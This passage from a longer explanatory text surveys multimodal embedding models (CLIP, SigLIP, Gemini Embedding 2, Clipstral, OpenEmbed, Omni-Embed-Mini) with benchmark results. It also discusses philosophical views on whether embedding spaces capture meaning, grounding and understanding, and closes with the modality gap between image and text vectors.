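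In 2021 CLIP's best model classified 76.2 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly without training on ImageNet's labels. The best previous system to do without those labels, from 2017, got 11.5 per cent. CLIP's score equalled that of ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs, though the best systems trained on the labels had reached 88.4 per cent by then. OpenAI also found that, across 20 datasets, classifying by category name was about as accurate as training a simple classifier on CLIP's image vectors with four labelled photographs per category. CLIP did badly at counting objects, sorting satellite images and spotting tumours in tissue samples.

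### SigLIP's yes-or-no loss

CLIP's loss makes all the scores in a row or column compete for shares of one total. When many computers split a batch between them, each one therefore needs embeddings from all the others. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, kept the two encoders and the grid but treated every cell as a separate question of whether this image and this text belong together. Their model, SigLIP, computes

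probability of a match = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t × cosine + b)))

The number t sharpens differences between scores, as a low temperature does, and the bias b shifts all the scores up or down. The model learns both, starting from t = 10 and b = −10. With these values, an image and a text at right angles have a match probability of about 0.00005. This is roughly right, since each image in a batch of 32,768 pairs matches one text in 32,768, or 0.00003 of them. Without the bias, the probability for an image and a text at right angles would start at 0.5, and the first training steps would go toward correcting a billion mismatches.

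On the same four chips, Zhai and colleagues could process 4,096 pairs at once with the new loss and only 2,048 with CLIP's. The new loss did clearly better in batches of under about 16,000 pairs, and the difference shrank in larger ones. SigLIP performed best with batches of 32,000 pairs. CLIP's loss performed best with 98,000 but still did not surpass SigLIP. Both losses treat every cell off the diagonal as a mismatch, even when a caption such as "a puppy eating" also fits another photograph in the batch. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is imperfect.

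A variant called SigLiT reverses DeViSE by keeping an already trained image encoder fixed and training only the text encoder, which learns to move texts towards the matching image vectors. It reached 84.5 per cent on ImageNet after two days of training on four chips.

SigLIP can give every label a low probability, so it could in principle reject them all. But according to *BiCLIP* (2026), programs that classify with SigLIP typically make the labels' probabilities add up to one, as with CLIP. SigLIP also keeps CLIP's modality gap, the separation between the regions that image and text embeddings occupy.

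### Language models that take in pictures

Google, Alibaba and others now build embedding models from multimodal language models, which take images and text together and answer in text. For example, a single request can contain a photograph of a puppy and the question "What should it eat?" *Gemini Embedding 2*, the technical report on Google's model, describes the steps in building it.

Gemini's software first converts the photograph and the question into tokens in one sequence, which is processed by a transformer that starts with Gemini's weights. Unlike Gemini when it writes text, the embedding model lets each token use information from the whole sequence, so the vector for "it" can include information from the puppy's pixels, and the vectors for the pixels can include information from the question. The model then averages the output vectors (mean pooling), and a linear projection, which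 starts from random weights, turns the average into the 3,072 numbers of the embedding.

Google uses the contrastive loss, with wrong partners from the same batch and, for many tasks, a hard negative as well. The loss skips any wrong partner identical to the right one, which matters in classification, where a batch may contain many photographs with the same label. Google also applies the loss to the first 768 and the first 1,536 numbers of each vector, so users can shorten the vectors to save storage and still get good results.

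Google trained the model in two stages. The first used very large batches of image, text and code pairs, many of them noisy, to turn a text-generating model into an embedding model. The second added audio, video and documents, along with the hard negatives. Every batch came from a single task, and the released weights are an average over several training runs. The announcement of *Gemini Embedding 2* lists limits for one request, including 8,192 tokens of text, six images, two minutes of video or a six-page PDF.

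Letting pixels and words interact helps only when they are part of the same input. To find a photograph from a typed sentence, Gemini Embedding 2 embeds the sentence and the photographs separately and compares them by cosine similarity, as CLIP does. Google tested it against models from Amazon and Voyage AI and its own older model. The first four rows below give recall@1, the percentage of queries for which the first result was correct. The last two give a ranking score from 0 to 100 that gives credit for correct results near the top.

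| Search | Gemini Embedding 2 | Amazon Nova | Voyage 3.5 | Google's older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption to photo (MSCOCO) | 62.9 | 57.2 | 58.1 | 53.1 |
| Caption to photo (Flickr30k) | 89.1 | 81.6 | 89.9 | 81.4 |
| Long caption to photo (DOCCI) | 93.4 | 84.0 | 83.8 | – |
| Photo to caption (MSCOCO) | 78.8 | 68.3 | 74.5 | 68.2 |
| Caption to video (Vatex) | 68.8 | 60.3 | 55.2 | 54.9 |
| Question to document page (ViDoRe V2) | 64.9 | 60.6 | 65.5 | 28.9 |

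Google's model leads in most rows, and Voyage's is slightly ahead in two. Google's lead is widest on the long captions. All four models score much lower on MSCOCO, probably because its captions are short descriptions of everyday scenes and several photographs may fit the same one.

The model also scored higher than Google's previous, text-only embedding model on a large set of text tests, 69.9 to 68.4. Adding pictures and sound evidently need not reduce performance on text, although the two models' training data also differ. On specialised pictures, the model did much better than older dual encoders. For microscope images, it placed the right text among its first five results 79.3 per cent of the time, compared with 46.7 per cent for the best CLIP model. For astronomy images, the figures were 64.4 and 31.6 per cent.

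Instead of placing images in the same space as text, a search company could have a model describe each picture in words and run ordinary semantic search on the descriptions. Google tested the equivalent for speech, comparing embedding spoken queries directly with transcribing them and embedding the transcripts. Direct embedding scored 73.99, and transcription scored 70.40. If transcription turns "recognize speech" into "wreck a nice beach", the search uses the wrong words. Automatic image captions could introduce similar errors, but this experiment covered only speech.

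### Clipstral and OpenEmbed

Mistral's *Clipstral* shows that the older design, with separate networks for pictures and text, is still competitive. The image encoder has 409 million parameters, the text encoder has 783 million, and an extra network for video has 50 million. Both encoders started from Mistral models already trained on other tasks.

The image encoder makes one token for every square of 28 by 28 pixels, so a picture 224 pixels wide and high becomes 64 tokens, and one of 1,036 pixels becomes 1,369. Clipstral pools the tokens' vectors by taking the largest value at each position. Applied to the three token vectors for "feeding young dogs" in the earlier example, this would give (1.2, 1.4, 0.6), where the mean gave (0.6, 0.8, 0). For text, Clipstral uses the last token's vector, and for a video it processes sampled frames one by one and then lets the tokens of all the frames interact.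 Clipstral uses the same loss as CLIP, on rows and columns. It draws on about 7.6 billion image-text pairs, 19 times CLIP's collection, and uses about 150,000 pairs in each training step.

Mistral compared Clipstral with other models whose weights anyone can download, averaging scores over several tests at each model's best image size. On image search, Clipstral reached a recall@1 of 80.2 per cent. The closest rival with under 4 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B, reached at most 77.5, and Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter version scored higher than Clipstral. Google's much smaller EmbeddingGemma 2, which Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in the paper of the same name as embedding text, images, sound and video in one space, reached at most 75.8. On image classification, Clipstral got 79.2 per cent, behind the 81.6 of a Meta dual encoder twice its size.

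Embedders built from multimodal language models did well at search in these tests but trailed the best dual encoders at classifying images. Mistral left out models that are available only as a paid service, so the results do not show how Clipstral compares with Gemini Embedding 2. The averages are also a poor guide to performance on small details in large pictures, where Clipstral and all the models it was compared with scored within 10 points of chance.

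*OpenEmbed* (Xie, December 2026) is similar in design to Google's model. Xie trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models on 51 million pairs from 122 datasets, combining contrastive learning with distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's output. Clipstral had about 150 times as many pairs available. OpenEmbed can presumably work with so few because the Qwen models had already learned to relate pictures to words.

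The largest version of OpenEmbed, with 9 billion parameters, scored 81.1 on the 36 image tasks of the standard MMEB-V2 benchmark. It did best on grounding, which means finding the part of a picture that a phrase describes, where it scored 97.6. It also beat the published scores of Google, Amazon and Voyage on DOCCI's long captions and on ViDoRe V3, a newer test of searching document pages. Tencent's largest model had reached 80.6 on the whole MMEB-V2 benchmark in August, according to *WeMM-Embedding* (2026), but that figure includes video and document tasks, so it isn't directly comparable with OpenEmbed's image score. Unlike the big companies, Xie published the training data as well as the model and code.

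### Captions as targets

Training a good text embedder on pictures usually makes it worse at text, because it changes the weights that produce the text vectors. *Omni-Embed-Mini* (Kurpath, Kaithakkodan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by freezing the text model's weights. As in DeViSE, images have to fit into an existing text space, but each image's target is the vector of a detailed caption rather than a label.

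For each training image, a 30-billion-parameter Alibaba model writes a caption, using the dataset's own short caption as a guide. The detailed version lists objects, their properties, the layout and any visible writing. The frozen text model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, embeds the caption, and the result is stored as the image's target. An image encoder processes the image, and a small network called a projector turns the encoder's output into vectors that the text model can process as if they were tokens. The same frozen text model processes these vectors and produces the image's embedding from the last token. Training adjusts the projector, and later the image encoder slightly, to bring the image's embedding close to its target. The loss has two parts, SigLIP's yes-or-no loss and 1 minus the cosine between the image and its caption. Frome and colleagues had found that pulling images towards their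 targets works poorly by itself. Here the SigLIP part adds a comparison with wrong captions.

The text vectors are exactly those of the original model, so someone who has already embedded a million documents with Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B could add photographs to the collection without embedding the documents again.

Caption quality made a large difference. When Kurpath and colleagues trained on the datasets' original short captions, the image score was 8.6 points lower and the video score fell from 18.80 to 4.74. This fits the problem with DeViSE's labels, since training puts little pressure on the image encoder to preserve anything the target leaves out. The detailed captions also contain the captioning model's errors, and Kurpath and colleagues did not check the captions for accuracy.

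Omni-Embed-Mini, with 0.9 billion parameters, trails larger models at finding pictures, sound and video. A version with 2.3 billion parameters averaged 51.39 over all kinds of input, ahead of Gemini Embedding 2 at 49.51 and behind e5-omni-7B, which is nearly four times its size, at 52.93. Its lead over Gemini came from images, video and documents. That lead is weak evidence for caption targets, because this version starts from an Alibaba model that could already embed images and video, and Kurpath and colleagues froze those parts too. *jina-embeddings-v5-omni* (Hönicke, 2026) also freezes trained encoders to preserve the existing geometry, and its results nearly match those of larger multimodal models.

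### Which steps of text search carried over

Image search uses the same lookup as text search, including the same software for approximate nearest-neighbour search. Kurpath and colleagues used one such library, Faiss, to find hard negatives during training. The contrastive loss needed only small changes. CLIP applies it to the columns of the similarity matrix as well as the rows, and SigLIP replaces it with a separate yes-or-no classification for each image-text pair. Google trains Gemini Embedding 2 on text pairs and image pairs with the same formula.

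The steps before the lookup changed more. The tokens are squares of pixels instead of pieces of words, and the best way to pool one kind may not suit the other, as Clipstral's two pooling methods show. A text embedder can train on pairs of sentences that mean the same thing, but a picture is paired with a caption that mentions only some of what it contains. In CLIP, a photograph's position therefore depends on what people on the internet write next to similar pictures, and in Omni-Embed-Mini it depends on what another model writes about them.

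The scores also need different handling when a collection mixes documents and images, because a loosely related document can outrank the right picture. *Omni2Vec* (Shen, 2026) addresses a version of this problem by adjusting the query's vector to favour the kind of result the user wants, such as a picture or a text, without changing the stored vectors.

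## Three views of what the analogy says about understanding

Even when language models handled only text, researchers disagreed about whether the models understood anything. In a 2022 survey of people who work on language processing, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

The arguments fall into three views. On the structure view, the arrangement of the space is itself a form of meaning. People who hold this view can take the analogy between text search and image search very seriously, since both would draw on the same body of meaning. On the sceptical view, a model can match queries to documents and captions to pictures without understanding any of them. Sceptics can accept the analogy and use it to argue that neither kind of search involves understanding, since few people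 think a search engine understands the pages it returns. On the use view, a space of vectors helps to explain understanding only through what the rest of the system does with the vectors, so the analogy covers too little of the system to settle whether the system understands.

### Arrangement as a form of meaning

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the boldest claim for structure, proposing that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows that objects cast on a wall. On this view, photographs and sentences are both shadows of one world, so models that learn from either should arrive at the same model of that world if they are large enough and their data is rich enough.

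Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect this. Fewer arrangements work for a thousand tasks than for ten, so training on more tasks narrows the options. If one arrangement is best, larger models are more likely to find it. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the options further. Huh and colleagues also compared existing models, though *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) disputes some of their measurements.

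The hypothesis has a mathematical core, which shows what an ideal contrastive model would learn in a simplified world made up of a series of separate events. Each event has exactly one photograph and one description, and no two events share either. The model trains only on the photographs. Its matching pairs are photographs of events that happened close together in time, and its mismatched pairs are photographs drawn at random. It learns to tell the two kinds of pairs apart by the inner product of the two photographs' vectors.

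Take two events, a and b. Among matching pairs, they turn up together at the rate P(a | b) × P(b), where P(b) is how often b happens and P(a | b) is how often a happens near b. Among random pairs, they turn up together at the rate P(a) × P(b). Dividing the matching rate by the random rate gives the odds that the pair is a match, and P(b) cancels out. The best score the model can give the pair is the logarithm of those odds, plus a constant:

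score(a, b) = log [ P(a | b) / P(a) ] + c

The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of a and b. It measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. The same sum works for ordinary objects. Suppose someone photographs a street at 1,000 moments, and a dog appears in 100 of the pictures, or a tenth of them. (These numbers are invented too.)

| Other thing in the picture | Pictures with it | Of those, pictures with a dog | Share with a dog | Share divided by 0.1 | Logarithm |
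|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a dog lead | 50 | 20 | 0.40 | 4 | 1.39 |
| a parked car | 400 | 40 | 0.10 | 1 | 0 |
| a cat | 100 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.2 | −1.61 |

Dogs and leads occur together four times as often as chance would produce, so an ideal model gives them a high score. The logarithm of this ratio is 0 for dogs and parked cars, which occur together about as often as chance would produce, and negative for dogs and cats, which occur together less often.

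The constant c must be the same for all events, because the inner product of a and b equals the inner product of b and a for every pair. The ranking of an event's pairs doesn't depend on this, because adding the same amount to all of an event's scores doesn't change which of its pairs score highest.

Each event has one photograph and one description, so the descriptions of two events occur near each other exactly as often as their photographs do. A model trained only on the descriptions therefore learns the same similarity score for any two events as a model trained only on the photographs, apart from a constant that can differ between the models.

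Several of these assumptions fail in the real world. Huh and colleagues point out that no sentence fully conveys a total solar eclipse and no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Their proof strictly holds only for one-to-one records. For other records, they suggest a weaker version in which two models agree up to a limit set by the information their data share. The proof also assumes separate events, enough data, training that reaches the best solution, and a world smooth enough for inner products to reproduce its pattern of co-occurrence exactly.

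Even where the assumptions hold, the proof does not show that a photograph's vector will lie near the vector of its description. Rotating all the description vectors together would leave every score between two descriptions unchanged but alter their distances from the photographs. CLIP aligns photographs and captions by training on them in pairs. Its loss has much the same form, so by the same reasoning its ideal score would measure how much more often a photograph and a caption occur together than they would by chance. That score would reflect what people post together, so true captions would usually score well, but so would a popular joke often posted with the photograph.

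A statistic about the world is not obviously a meaning, but Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, offer an argument that can connect the two. They defend conceptual role theory, on which a word gets its meaning mostly from its relations to other concepts. Their main example is "postage stamp". People would accept a stamp made of clear glass, a stamp bigger than a house, or one that exists only online, though nobody considered all these cases when learning the word. They would accept them because a stamp is something a person pays for and attaches to a letter to have it delivered. When credit cards arrived as a new form of payment, everyone knew at once that they could buy stamps with one. On this view, the meaning of "postage stamp" comes mostly from these relations, rather than from the pieces of gummed paper it refers to.

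Reference, the link between a word and the things it picks out, is then one aspect of meaning that matters for some words and not for others. "Justice" has no object to point at, and people can think about an aphid-sized accordion although none exists. Text can teach a model much of the rest of meaning because people with concepts wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity produced them. Sight would enrich a model's concepts, as the discovery that water is H₂O enriched the concept of water, but "water" meant something before anyone knew its chemistry. Piantadosi and Hill add that nobody can tell what meanings a model has from its training data or its design, and that one has to examine how its internal states relate to one another.

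An embedding space shows only one such relation, closeness, and conceptual roles need more. A short distance between "stamp" and "letter" doesn't record that the stamp goes on the letter, or that someone pays for it. Piantadosi and Hill base their argument on what whole language models can do, such as telling coherent stories and answering factual questions, so it is weaker for a model that only outputs a vector.

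Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) raise a different objection in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Any number of networks of concepts could be internally consistent, and nothing inside a network determines which one fits the actual world. For example, "left" and "right" are opposites, and both go with "hand", "turn" and "side", so most of the relations would survive if a model swapped the two throughout.

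The usual reply is that few words are as interchangeable as that pair. "Dog" has thousands of relations, and hardly any would still hold if it were swapped with "submarine". Piantadosi and Hill cite a program that translated between languages by aligning their word vectors, with no prior knowledge of which words matched. In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2023) used a simple linear transformation to map the vectors of text-only models onto those of image-only models. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that findings like these show that text statistics can contain an implicit grounding, a link from words to the world.

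Huh and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and compare it to William Molyneux's 1688 question of whether a person born blind who gained sight would recognise by eye the shapes they knew by touch. Children who gained sight after being blind from birth could not do so at once but learned quickly. On this reasoning, a language model that has never processed a picture already has most of what it needs, and pairs of pictures and captions mainly save time. A sceptic can answer that fitting a map between two spaces usually takes some known pairs of words and pictures, and that those pairs provide the grounding.

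### Matching without understanding

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as the relation between an expression and the communicative intent it can evoke, and understanding as the process of getting from the expression to the intent. Someone who says "Open the window!", for example, wants a window opened. They argue that a system trained only on the form of language, such as marks on a page, has no data from which to learn how expressions relate to intents.

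Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns the statistical patterns well enough to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and poses as B. Small talk goes well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. The octopus has never come across a coconut or a rope. It may notice that the words occur in similar contexts to "mango" and "nail", so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that when A talked about ropes and nails. A accepts the reply, since people who write English usually mean something by it. Later a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks, and the octopus can't help.

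In the catapult episode, the octopus does semantic search by finding earlier messages that resemble the new one and returning the reply that went with them. Bender and Koller accept that neural networks capture similarity of meaning, but call similarity "only a weak reflection of actual meaning".

In a second thought experiment, a model trains on English text and a huge collection of photographs, but nothing connects any sentence to any photograph. Someone then shows it a photograph and asks how many of the dogs are jumping. Bender and Koller's point is that this test is patently unfair, because the training data lack the link between words and images that the question depends on. Huh and colleagues' argument implies that a model could find much of that link by comparing how the sentences are arranged with how the photographs are arranged. This is the clearest conflict between the structure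 view and the sceptical one.

CLIP's data do link text to images. Bender and Koller allow that a model could learn meaning from text with added data, as far as those data represent what the speaker meant to convey. They also say that the octopus could not pick out the right object for a word from a set of physical objects, and CLIP does something close to this when it matches a photograph to a caption. Their argument therefore applies fully to text search but much less to image search. A photograph still gives little evidence of intent, such as whether the person who captioned it was selling a dog or looking for a lost one.

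The octopus argument combines a claim about definitions with a prediction that learning from form alone would lead to failures. GPT-2 did fail in 2019, when Bender and Koller gave it a version of the bear emergency and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" But the prediction has held up badly since then. By 2023, as Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out, language models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. The claim about definitions is harder to test, because Bender and Koller can reinterpret a success. They write that if programs learned to translate accurately from untranslated text alone, this would suggest that accurate translation does not require understanding.

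Bender and Koller start from an older argument. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagines someone who has to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more symbols, and the learner never finds out what any of them is about. Harnad thinks the solution is to connect some basic words to sensory input and then define other words by combining the basic ones.

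That proposal separates two abilities that the search analogy treats as one. Discrimination means judging how alike two things are, which a person can do with two horses without knowing what a horse is. Identification means deciding whether something belongs to a category and giving it the category's name. Cosine similarity measures likeness, so it corresponds to discrimination. Zero-shot classification only picks the closest of the labels it is given, although it resembles identification.

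Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn the features that separate horses from everything easily confused with them, and CLIP's image encoder does roughly this. But a list of names, even well-connected ones, is still "an inert taxonomy" unless the names can be combined by rule. Someone who can identify horses and stripes can recognise a zebra on first sight after being told it is a horse with stripes. If CLIP's score merely added up associations, a plain horse beside a striped blanket would match "a horse with stripes" almost as well as a zebra does.

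In *Language Writ Large*, a later paper about ChatGPT, Harnad (2024) still finds that the model has no direct connection, through senses or movement, between its words and what they refer to. One reply is that people often lack this connection too. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen that speakers can refer to the mathematician Peano or the Andromeda galaxy without having perceived them, because they belong to a community that has used the names. Language models learn from that community's writing, so their words may refer to the same things. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) answers that the writing already had meaning before a model processed it. On this account, the models get around the grounding problem without solving it, and they can only subtract from the meaning that people supplied, as when they make up facts.

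*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) compares language models directly with search and calls what they do "universal approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns stored items exactly, a language model rebuilds a probable continuation word by word, so it may neither reproduce its training text nor work out an answer. Approximate retrieval is a looser idea than semantic search, since the model has no list of documents to rank.

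Kambhampati's group tested the idea on Blocks World, a standard puzzle about restacking blocks in the right order. GPT-4 produced correct plans for about 30 per cent of the problems. Its performance collapsed when the researchers gave the actions and objects misleading or unfamiliar names but changed nothing else, although ordinary planning software has no trouble with new names. They concluded that the familiar names had been prompting its memory. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these results don't show what today's much stronger models can do. The same test can still be used on any model. Like the pizza-box test for text embeddings, it changes the words and keeps the meaning.

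A drop after renaming does not prove that a system cannot reason. Piantadosi and Hill cite evidence that people's formal reasoning also depends on a problem's subject matter, and that larger language models show the same tendency more strongly. The renaming test shows how much a model relies on familiar wording, which people also do to some extent.

### What the rest of the system does with the vectors

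The use view begins with a problem about error, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) takes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If dogs reliably cause a certain state in a brain or a network, and a horse in poor light sometimes causes it too, people would say that the system has mistaken a horse for a dog. But if the state stands for whatever causes it, it stands for "dog, or horse in poor light", and the system has made no mistake. Correlation alone can't decide between these descriptions.

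The same problem arises in an embedding space. If a photograph of a horse at dusk is embedded next to the text "a photo of a dog", the distances are the same whether one calls this an error or says that the region covers both dogs and dimly lit horses. Landau and Keren therefore think that even close agreement between models supports only the conclusion that they have developed similar useful structures, not that they represent reality.

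We can call the horse's position an error only if we know what the state is for. In teleosemantics, a tradition in philosophy, a state's function comes from its history. A state in an animal's brain represents predators if evolution kept it because it helped the animal respond to predators. This seems to exclude machines, and it also excludes Swampman, an imaginary exact copy of a person created by accident when lightning strikes. Landau and Keren favour a version by the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which learning from feedback can also give a state its function. What a state represents then depends partly on the later parts of the system that use it. Landau and Keren recommend studying which components of a network act on a vector and what those components accomplish with it.

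Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a related position by distinguishing the senses in which researchers use the word "grounding". There are at least five, and most have some counterpart in search.

| Kind of grounding | What it links | Example in search |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | words to other words | "bad guy" lies near "villain" |
| Sensorimotor | words to sensory or motor representations | a caption's vector lies near a photograph's |
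| Communicative | one speaker's sense of a word to another's | the system asks whether "boxer" means the dog |
| Epistemic | words to a store of information | a language model answers from retrieved documents |
| Referential | words or vectors to things in the world | in dispute |

All but the last connect one representation to another, so they don't explain how any representation comes to be about the world. The vectors for a photograph and its caption are both just numbers. Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate this with an imaginary device that records everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth. A network trained to predict these recordings would link words to sights and movements in rich detail, but it would still have only data that people generated through their own contact with the world.

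On this view, referential grounding requires two things. The first is a causal connection that carries information, as smoke carries information about fire. Language models have this connection indirectly, through the people who wrote their training text. Most people have never been near enriched uranium either, but they can still think about it because other people told them about it. The second is a history that gives the system a function it can fail at, with a standard of success in the world. Next-word prediction doesn't supply such a history, since its standard is the next word in the text. Training on human feedback can, because the raters reward true answers, so a false answer fails by a standard outside language.

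Coelho Mollo and Millière apply that requirement to CLIP and reject the common belief that pictures automatically ground a model. CLIP connects words with images, but they see "no obvious mechanism" by which contrastive training would give it a function whose success is judged against the world. Training treats whichever caption came with a photograph as the right answer. If someone posted a picture of a sleeping dog with the words "my lazy son", training rewards the model for matching them. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a text-only chatbot trained for truthfulness may be better grounded than CLIP, and that multimodal models need some further source of correction.

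There are two reasons to doubt this verdict. First, people who rate answers reward what they believe, which isn't always true, so feedback and captions may differ only in degree. Second, most people who caption photographs are also trying to describe them. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that a function doesn't have to succeed every time, since prey animals often react to predators that aren't there. But that reply would also support the case for CLIP, if captions are accurate often enough.

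*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière say their argument leaves open the question of understanding. They think grounded states may be a crucial step towards understanding but are probably not enough for it, just as neurons that detect edges represent edges without knowing anything about them. The use view therefore sets out what to look for in a system but gives no test that would settle the dispute over understanding.

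### Words to words and words to things

In *Lexical Competence*, the philosopher Diego Marconi (2003) divides the ability to use words into inferential and referential competence, a distinction that helps to show what images add. Inferential competence relates words to one another, as when someone knows that a beech is a tree and loses its leaves in autumn. Referential competence applies words to things, as when someone picks out the beech in a wood. Many people have inferential competence with the word "beech" but could not pick out the tree. Marconi argues that the two abilities are separate and cites research on people with brain damage as evidence. *Inferential and referential competence* accepts the distinction as a starting point but describes the neural basis of inferential competence as particularly puzzling.

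A text embedding model has some inferential competence but no referential competence. It places "puppy care" near "feeding young dogs", but it couldn't pick a puppy out of a row of animals. Even its inferential competence is partial, because being a dog implies being an animal but not the reverse, and cosine similarity is the same in both directions. Instructions that mark one text as the query and the other as the document can make the scores differ by direction, but the scores still don't show which text follows from the other.

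Adding images gives a model the beginnings of referential competence. Given the word "puppy" and ten photographs, CLIP can usually find the puppy. Text search involves no ability of this kind, but the phrase "semantic search with pictures" hides the difference because the arithmetic is the same for both. CLIP's ability works best for words whose examples look alike. A picture of a typical postage stamp shows paper, perforations and perhaps a monarch's head, but according to Piantadosi and Hill, a stamp needs none of these.

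The two competences can also develop unevenly in machines, since a model can get better at applying words to pictures while falling behind text-only models at relating words to one another. DeViSE took its word vectors from a model trained only on text, while CLIP learned both its text and image representations from captioned images. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite evidence that training like CLIP's severely limits how much sentence structure a model learns, compared with training on text alone.

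The three views differ on what adding images contributes to understanding. On the structure view, images add detail to a network of concepts that was already meaningful. For Harnad, they ground the basic names, but the system still lacks the ability to combine those names. Coelho Mollo and Millière see only a link between two sets of vectors until some standard of success ties that link to the world.

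### Five questions

The three views lead to different predictions about how embedding models behave, which researchers can test. Few of the writers address every question, so some of these predictions are inferences from their arguments.

| Question | Structure view | Sceptical view | Use view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do images and text share one space? | Images lie among themselves as their captions do, even if the two groups sit apart. | Vectors line up only as far as the training pairs reward it. | A separation matters only where some later step depends on it. |
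| Do models trained apart arrange things alike? | Yes, and more so as models grow and their data improve. | Perhaps, but the likeness won't tell a text-only model which things its words pick out. | Perhaps, but models with similar arrangements may still behave differently. |
| Does the score register who has which property? | It should, given enough good data. | Often not, because the right words and objects are enough for a high score. | The vector may hold the information even if the score ignores it. |
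| How many distinctions can one vector hold? | Enough for most purposes, and longer vectors will hold more. | Too few, since language combines words without limit. | It depends on what reads the vector. |
| Do models that answer in words work by search? | They use a space arranged by meaning, in which related inputs lie close together. | Largely yes, so unfamiliar wording should hurt them badly. | Only a study of what later layers do with the vectors can tell. |

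On the first question, the structure view allows images and text to occupy separate regions. Huh and colleagues' proof fixes the distances among photographs and the distances among descriptions, but places no condition on the distance between the two groups. Evidence of separate regions would contradict the claim that a picture and its caption have the same coordinates, but it wouldn't refute the hypothesis. A finding that the neighbours of a photograph differ from the neighbours of its caption would count against it.

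Sceptics can accept that separately trained models have a good deal in common, because people took the photographs and wrote the text about the same things. The dispute is over how much this similarity shows about understanding. The kind of similarity measured also matters, and *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates agreement about which items are neighbours from agreement about distances. For the use view, the important question is whether models with similar representations also behave alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), for instance, reports language models that represent their inputs similarly but reason about them differently.

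The structure view's riskiest prediction is about properties. A picture of a red car and a blue dog should occur more often with a caption that says so than with one that swaps the colours, so an ideal contrastive model would score the true caption higher. If real models fail at this, a defender can blame scarce data, because few captions on the internet come with a near-identical false one. That defence weakens if models keep failing as their data grow. The sceptical view would be hard to defend if the failures disappeared. On the use view, the test is whether another program, given the same vector, can recover which colour belongs to which object.

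Sceptics care how much fits into one vector because Harnad requires names to combine by rule. A sentence can always add another object with another property, while an embedding has a fixed length. Defenders of the structure view can treat this as an engineering limit. On the use view, the limit depends on both the vector and the method used to read it, since cosine similarity reduces 3,072 numbers to one, and a network that processes all of them could use far more of the information in them.

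The last question extends the analogy from embedding models to systems that answer questions about pictures. If Kambhampati is right, a question about a photograph works as a query, and the answer resembles whatever usually went with similar pictures and questions. Such a system should do well on ordinary scenes and badly on pictures that contradict what is usual, such as one of a dog with five legs. On the structure view, these errors can occur but should decrease as models improve. On the use view, a correct answer isn't enough to settle whether the system understands. A researcher would have to change the part of the vector that seems to represent the number of legs and see whether the answer changes to match.

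## Whether images and text share one space

OpenAI trained CLIP's two encoders to give a photograph and its caption similar vectors. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) embedded 5,000 captioned photographs with CLIP and found that the photographs occupied one region of the space and the captions a completely separate one. They called this separation the modality gap and measured it as the distance between the average image vector and the average text vector. For CLIP the distance was 0.82, where the maximum is 2 because every vector has length 1. They found similar gaps in models for video, medical images and protein sequences.

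CLIP does not give a photograph of a German Shepherd and the words "German Shepherd" nearly the same coordinates, although the simplest version of the analogy suggests it would. It still finds photographs from typed sentences very well.

### Ranking photographs across the gap

Search can work across a gap because a ranking depends only on the differences between scores. Suppose the first number in an embedding measures how dog-like a thing is, the second how cat-like it is, and the third marks the medium, with 1 for text and −1 for a photograph. The text "dog" is then (1, 0, 1), and a collection of three items gets these scores against it:

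| Item | Embedding | Cosine with the text "dog" | Embedding after centring | New cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| photo of a dog | (1, 0, −1) | 0 | (0.5, −0.5, 0) | 1 |
| photo of a cat | (0, 1, −1) | −0.5 | (−0.5, 0.5, 0) | −1 |
| text "cat" | (0, 1, 1) | 0.5 | (−0.5, 0.5, 0) | −1 |

The photograph of the dog ranks first among the photographs. The third number lowers both photographs' scores by 0.5, so their order doesn't change. But it raises the score of the text "cat" by 0.5, so in a mixed collection that text ranks above the photograph of the dog.

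Subtracting each medium's average from its vectors, which is called centring, corrects the ranking. The two text vectors average (0.5, 0.5, 1) and the two photograph vectors average (0.5, 0.5, −1). After the subtraction, every vector's third number is 0, and the text "dog" has the same vector as the photograph of a dog.

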